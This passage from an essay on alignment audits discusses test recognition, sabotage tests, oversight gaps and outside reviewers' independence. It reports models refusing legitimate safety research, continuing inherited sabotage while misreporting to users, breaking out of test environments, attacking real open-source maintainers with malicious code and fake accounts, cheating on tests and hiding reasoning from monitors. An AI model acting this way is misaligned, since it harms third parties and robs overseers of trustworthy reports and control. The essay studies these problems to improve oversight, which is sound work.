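A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and then behave as usual. Researchers can measure recognition by asking a model whether a transcript came from a test. They search models' answers and written reasoning to measure how often models mention testing unprompted. Finding out whether recognition changes behaviour is much harder, because it requires knowing what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

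A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual, depending on what it thinks is going on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If the model thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test then overestimates its misbehaviour. The test underestimates misbehaviour if the model behaves better than usual because it thinks someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend.

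### Would a research assistant sabotage safety work?

AISI's alignment tests show how hard it is to interpret a clean result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. A second AI model, running a modified version of Petri, played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands.

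The assistant had to improve, change or monitor an AI model, for example by generating training data to reduce its self-preservation. The researchers varied the purpose and method of the research, whether the assistant itself was the model to be changed, and whether it worked alone or with a user. In every task, the assistant could commit sabotage by doing poor work.

An AI judge flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. They objected, for instance, that some self-preservation was valid or that a model should not help to train itself. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. A refusal leaves no work to check for sabotage, so the tests gave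 less evidence about Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a follow-up that tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. None of them spontaneously sabotaged the research, and the two newest, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never refused. The researchers also started the models partway through sabotage that another model had begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user did not match its reasoning. Models may seldom start from such a history in practice, but the result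 shows that a model that passes one kind of test can still do badly in another. When asked, all the models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use.

### How often models mention the test

In the April study, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not recognise the possibility.

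In later cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Claude models raised the possibility unprompted much more often. The unprompted rate reached 96% for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

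These figures do not form a single trend, because the scenarios and counting rules differed. The 96% also includes cases in which the model merely considered the possibility. But the problem extends beyond one developer or tester. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that the issue has come up in outside reviews by Apollo Research and METR.

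A long audit might still catch a model that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If the model suspected 96% of an auditor's 1,000 conversations, 40 would remain in which it might act on a hidden goal. If it did so in one in ten of those, the auditor would have a 98.5% chance of seeing it at least once. If it did so in one in 100, the chance would be 33%. With only 40 useful conversations, a clean result would put an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate in unsuspected conversations, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were unsuspected. To calculate this bound, the auditor would have to know which conversations the model did not suspect, and the model's written reasoning may not show that.

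A model that suspects tests everywhere might also hold back in real use. Souly and Kirk's team makes a similar point about tasks that look suspicious in themselves. If people also give the model these tasks in real use, the tasks will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test will still be a fair sample. The danger is a model that suspects tests but not real use. Models occasionally mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this suspicion appeared in 0.76% of one model's internal traffic, far below the rates in many tests.

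### Does recognition change behaviour?

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers because they expected models to behave better under test. The difference may be partly due to what a model thinks a test is for; it might, for example, treat a warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately measure how often models respect warnings in production.

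Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity in Mythos Preview associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated with misuse and behaved deceptively slightly but consistently more often, according to akulakov in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*. This is more direct evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour than a mention of testing in a transcript, because the researchers changed the model's apparent recognition and observed how its behaviour changed.

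Anthropic has also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for conversations in which recognising the test shaped a specific choice. An AI judge found that it had in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2 and 32% with Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the audit's results.

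The user's identity can matter too. In their August 2026 study of user awareness, Zhong and colleagues at Transluce gave Claude models 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, other celebrities and members of the general public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity and included grading answers, estimating the chance of solving a hard problem and predicting whether the model would follow through on a choice.

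The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. The effects were larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

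The researchers then used Askell's identity to test 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower than with ordinary users for 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

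A small drop in stated confidence is a much smaller change than concealing a goal. But auditors tend to use invented people and companies in their scenarios, and some tools show the model the user's real email address. Either could make an audit differ from ordinary use without any sign of it in the transcript.

### When the targets were real

During several cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, models attacked real systems. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* explains that the models reached those systems in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment before attacking Hugging Face. Irregular, an outside testing company, gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access by mistake, while AISI gave the models it tested access deliberately. These incidents show what models did when the consequences were real, but they are not samples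 of ordinary use, because the models were still working on test problems.

AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model often described the people involved as simulated. But Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a passage in which it concluded that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

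Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation to see whether the mistaken belief explained the attack. They started Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But the attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs.

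Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. An auditor who relied on interviews would have received the right answers from all of them.

An explicit prohibition worked better than facts about the target. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found a similar effect in simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. In the scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, the model took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs. Adding the rule that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced this to four of 49.

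Mythos 5 also gave poor arguments for its belief that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the model was probably motivated to complete its assigned task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

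If they are right, the incident is weak evidence of a hidden goal, because the developers wanted the model to complete its task, though not to attack strangers along the way. It is much stronger evidence against assuming that a model will stop once it has good reason to think people could get hurt.

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task.

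| Model | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models seem to have improved after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's seem to have got worse, but test recognition complicates both comparisons. The later Claude models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the models' better behaviour to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its command results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently with a real target.

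It would be a mistake to dismiss an attack because the model called its target simulated. Mythos 5 said the same about real people.

### Making tests harder to recognise

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. For the April study, AISI copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It then took tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, ran them through the simulation and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Better simulation can remove mistakes in the test environment, but a task that is rare in ordinary work still looks unusual.

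When the model mentioned a test, AISI's simulator could also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. This lowers the recorded rate of suspicion, but it may partly do so by selecting conversations in which the model suspects a test without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues expected this effect to be minor with the models they tested, but it could matter more as models mention their suspicions less.

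Using real systems would avoid many of the simulation's mistakes, but the July incident shows that doing so can be dangerous. UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests afterwards. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. Auditors will therefore have to rely heavily on simulations, but OpenAI warns that environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

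### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Auditors could repeat Anthropic's experiment of suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. If the model then behaves much worse, its good behaviour in the original test deserves less trust. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need white-box access partly for this reason.

If a model misbehaves more after auditors suppress the internal pattern linked to recognising a test, the cause can be hard to identify. Suppressing a pattern may damage other abilities or make the model behave oddly, much as steering towards honesty produced false confessions in AuditBench. Auditors could check for this by suppressing an unrelated pattern equally strongly. If misbehaviour rose just as much, they would have no reason to attribute the original increase to test recognition. Finding no increase after suppressing the recognition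 pattern would be weaker evidence, since auditors might have missed some of the activity involved.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight of AI systems might fail. It concluded that evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. It considered white-box methods a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to compensate for the loss of other evidence. A December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

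### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone. He wants them to find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by proposals to have people evaluate random samples of real interactions. He objects that sampling does not let auditors anticipate new problems.

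Real use can show whether a test's results carry over, as it did when OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in tests. But it is a dangerous way to discover that a model will help build a weapon, and a hidden goal that depends on a rare opportunity might never appear in the sample of real use. OpenAI adds that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action prevent researchers from seeing what would have followed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made the attack seem acceptable.

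OpenAI tries to combine the advantages of tests and real use by replaying conversations from production, with identifying details removed, and letting new models continue them. This can be done before a model's release and gives every model the same starting point. For tasks that require tools, however, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and its mistakes can reveal to the tested model that it is in a test. The conversations also come from people using earlier models, so they may not include the opportunities that a more capable model will have.

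### Checking the training records

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but its training records do not change when an auditor opens them, so they avoid part of the problem. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to investigate how a behaviour developed. An auditor with these records could see whether a model stopped misbehaving after training that rewarded good conduct in general or after training on situations that closely resembled the tests. In the second case, good test results would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

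The July incident shows why information about training would help. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, whether or not the evidence supported them. They could test for this behaviour but lacked the training details needed to establish its cause.

Training records can also mislead auditors, because a model that recognises training might behave well there for the same reason it behaves well in audits. The training data might still contain clues, as it did in the 2025 auditing game, but a goal that emerged gradually from ordinary training might not leave clues that are as easy to find.

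## Whether outside reviewers can check and report freely

A developer decides who may see its training records, and often what reviewers may publish about them. The odds rule can't account for this by itself, because it uses only the reports that reach the regulator. If a company can block an unwelcome report, or an auditor softens one to keep its access, agreement among the remaining reports is weaker evidence than it seems.

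METR's reviews of Anthropic are an unusually detailed public record of how outside review works. Since 2025 Anthropic has argued in several reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has published five reviews of those reports. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to models and free tokens.

### The first review and a corrected answer

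The series began in October 2025 with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR agreed, but had a reservation about Anthropic's view that Opus 4 could not carry out a deception on a complex task without leaving signs of it, for example in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model could keep quiet about a bad motive without planning to, out of a habit learned in training, especially if training had penalised it for writing such thoughts down.

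METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that only the company could confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR could not publish the answers, but it disclosed that one had changed. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

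An outsider's question had led to a correction in the evidence, but METR had to rely on Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's own mistake. To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it finished the review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that person's account. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into successive models, which Anthropic used to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

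Anthropic's redactions were small and clearly marked. They mostly concerned how the company trains its models and filters their data, and METR thought them justified. Anthropic also read METR's review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing in it. An earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three and nine, largely because Anthropic improved its report in response, so readers of the final documents see a stronger argument than METR first received.

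### Doubts about the alignment assessment

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment.

METR doubted the assessment was sensitive enough for a clean result to give strong assurance. The model might have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, which suggested it could have missed more. In its own software tests, METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

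METR also criticised the evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. Five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, and if it did, the unanimous result is much weaker evidence.

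METR saw the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and thought the removals reasonable. It also sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers persuaded it to drop objections. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused safety research less often than earlier models. AISI had found such refusals in Opus 4.5, and METR wanted to know why they had decreased. It withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained in private. The explanation may have been excellent, but readers cannot examine it and have to rely on METR's judgment.

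In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that its own test of whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less able to do this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes.

METR was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful and anyone can check it, but an auditor who has to decide before release won't have it.

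### Accepting a conclusion but not its argument

By May 2026, METR still agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but no longer agreed with the argument for it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D).

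Much of the problem was another staff survey. In its summary of the review, METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and Anthropic's counting of one missing response as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR had seen some non-public material, but it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR had no redactions to assess this time.

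Anthropic's argument contributed little to METR's confidence, so a regulator should give most of the weight to METR's tests and to the public record. A regulator who recorded only the verdicts would miss this and count the case as a third agreement between METR and Anthropic.

### What METR could see in late 2026

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026, and METR reviewed two sections of it with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They called the review relatively lightweight. Without other evidence, they had to trust the report's account of Anthropic's tests and safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.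 In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR had much more to work with for the section on automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

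This led to METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic so far. In August Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had crossed an early warning threshold, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Greater access probably helped METR reach this view, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much the access mattered.

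The public could check much less of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

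Readers can still see some of METR's reasoning. Bot Mutiny explains that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders can weigh these explanations, but METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much harder to assess because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

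Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some evidence from the public, but a weaker one for limiting the check to one evaluator, because a second team could examine the same evidence in confidence and report whether it reached the same conclusions.

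### Silent exits and missing reports

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

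The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they received a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether any others left besides the four that stayed. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

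Missing reports can change a regulator's conclusion. Suppose five auditors with the error rates from the running example examine a model. Three find nothing and two raise alarms, but the company blocks the two reports that raise alarms. A regulator who sees only the other three would put the probability of a hidden goal at 1.0%, but one who sees all five would put it at 26%.

The regulator can correct for some of this if it knows how many audits began. If a company blocks only alarms, an auditor's silence is as informative as an alarm. If the company also blocks reports for innocent reasons, silence is weaker evidence, but the regulator can still ask what happened. The public has no way to notice when an auditor silently drops out. For the March 2026 review, however, Anthropic had a veto but let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if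 the review had never appeared.

METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with developers influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. One reader commented that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions.

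Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is more troubling, because a regulator might well want to know which company's safeguards are weakest. All of these choices favour the developers, so their effects add up.

### How much evidence should investigators publish?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR carried out with Redwood Research, raises a related dispute about what readers need to judge an inquiry. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder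 for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly one.

Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it is about as good as her own. But she acknowledges that the investigators did not publish their prompts or code. A sceptic could object that nobody else can repeat the analysis without them. This matters little for the count of agents on the message board but more for conclusions about the agents' motives, since sorting the tens of thousands of messages and files differently might suggest a different motive.

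Cotra also doubts that verifying companies' claims should be the priority, since most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have investigators produce new evidence. The May review supports her view, because METR's own tests did more to establish the conclusion than Anthropic's argument did.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

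Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Embedded evaluators can examine that information and share reasoned conclusions. The 2025 review supports this approach, because an embedded team might have found the training pressure on the model's reasoning in the records, instead of waiting for Anthropic to correct its answer. The team could also follow up on a surprising document or ask an engineer about it, which is difficult for a reviewer who receives a finished report.

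Some information remains off limits, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. The architecture could matter because one item on METR's 2025 checklist was whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between the words it produced, which might let it do reasoning that nobody could read. Evaluators who can't see the architecture may have to accept the company's answer.

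Even with full access, six outside evaluators can read only a limited amount. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its own case. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and rotate their staff. He expects six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

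Even honest evaluators may come to see things as the company does, which is usually called capture. Researchers who share an office with Anthropic's safety staff will hear the same explanations for odd results and may stop questioning them. Their access would then reduce errors from missing information but make their mistakes more like the company's. It would help to rotate evaluators, as bank regulators rotate examiners, and to have some colleagues outside the company review the findings before hearing Anthropic's explanations.

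Critics have also questioned METR's funding. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats, without checking it, a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares donated by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund organisations that support METR. Moskovitz has said that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Even if Bass is right, a donor's shares are a much weaker reason for bias than a fee from Anthropic would be, and they don't show that any METR finding is wrong. They would be a good reason for METR to disclose its funders' holdings.

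OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The attestation rule guards against rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that might exist only in an employee's memory.

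### An experiment with auditors' incentives

All these arrangements let developers choose their own evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) presents strong experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat that the resulting incentives can corrupt an audit. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to commission private pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

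The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system in which plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were instead assigned at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors missed at least 88% of the violations. A passing report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

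Because the researchers assigned the plants at random, they could attribute the improvement to the new rules, but they changed several rules together, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. METR already avoids one of the old system's problems by refusing payment. But developers still choose which evaluators get access, and an evaluator that loses access cannot do its next assessment, so access can create an incentive similar to payment.

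Gujarat's remedies would also need some adapting for AI. An engineer can recheck a chimney by measuring its smoke again, but nobody can measure a model's hidden goal directly. A second team could instead reanalyse a random sample of the first team's transcripts, or secretly add models with planted goals to that team's workload. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because so few are qualified.

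Someone other than the company's managers could at least choose the auditor. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when the report came out. Such a request would reduce the managers' influence without a new law.

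### Counting origins instead of reports

When reviewers do publish a finding, many others repeat it. METR's November estimate appeared in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Rodriguez's podcast and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, among other places. All three got the estimate from METR, so they count as one source.

The odds rule explains why. If R1 is METR's report, R2 a newspaper's account of it and G the claim, the newspaper multiplies the odds by

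P(R2 | R1, G) / P(R2 | R1, not G)

If a newspaper would print METR's finding whether or not it was true, its story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Counting such repeats as new evidence can cause large errors. In the running example, one alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 40%. A regulator who mistook five news stories about that alarm for five more independent alarms would put the probability at 99.98%.

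Counting sources properly means tracing how each person learned of the claim back to someone who observed something. Reports with the same origin count once. A journalist who also interviews engineers or analyses new data adds an origin, but only for the claims those engineers or data support.

Repeating a claim can also change it. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, METR said it had not seen convincing evidence of significant bottlenecks that would slow Anthropic's progress within 12 months, and that it might be missing some. The article's own text said researchers had found that there were no bottlenecks. If several articles made the same change, the mistake would seem more credible.

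A single report can also draw on several separate sources of evidence. Different parts of the argument in METR's March 2026 review relied on Anthropic's tests, METR's own software tests, other groups' published research and the model's record in public use. But the five reviews are not five independent opinions about Anthropic, because the same organisation wrote them all, Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, and the May review reused private information from an earlier one.

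McCandlish's statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own is harder to assess. He has direct knowledge of Anthropic and could have disagreed, so his agreement somewhat supports METR's analysis. It supports the data less, because the data came from his own company. It is also unclear whether he had a motive to play the finding down, because Anthropic was calling for slower progress while preparing to sell shares to the public.

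Whistleblowers can be valuable new sources of evidence because they may have seen things that the company did not show its auditors. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote in an essay that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes the essay and mentions that Robinson repeated his concerns on a podcast. The essay, the podcast and the commentary all draw on one source, Robinson. He knows OpenAI's safety work at first hand, but his judgement of other companies may rest on what former colleagues told him.

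Other employees who complain about the same company are separate sources if they describe different events or witnessed the same event themselves. They are less independent if they formed their views together. An auditor's interviews can also overlap with these accounts. For example, if a whistleblower had already spoken to METR, a finding based on that interview would not independently confirm the whistleblower's story.

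Anonymous sources are harder to trace. In its story on the embedded evaluators, CNA cites one person familiar with Anthropic's negotiations and "a separate person" familiar with the labs' past dealings. Readers can tell only from the word "separate" that these are two people, but the two spoke about different things, so neither confirms the other.

In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the company's risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. It would be a mistake to treat this single statement from the company as assurance from every silent employee that nothing was wrong.

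## What a certificate can truthfully say

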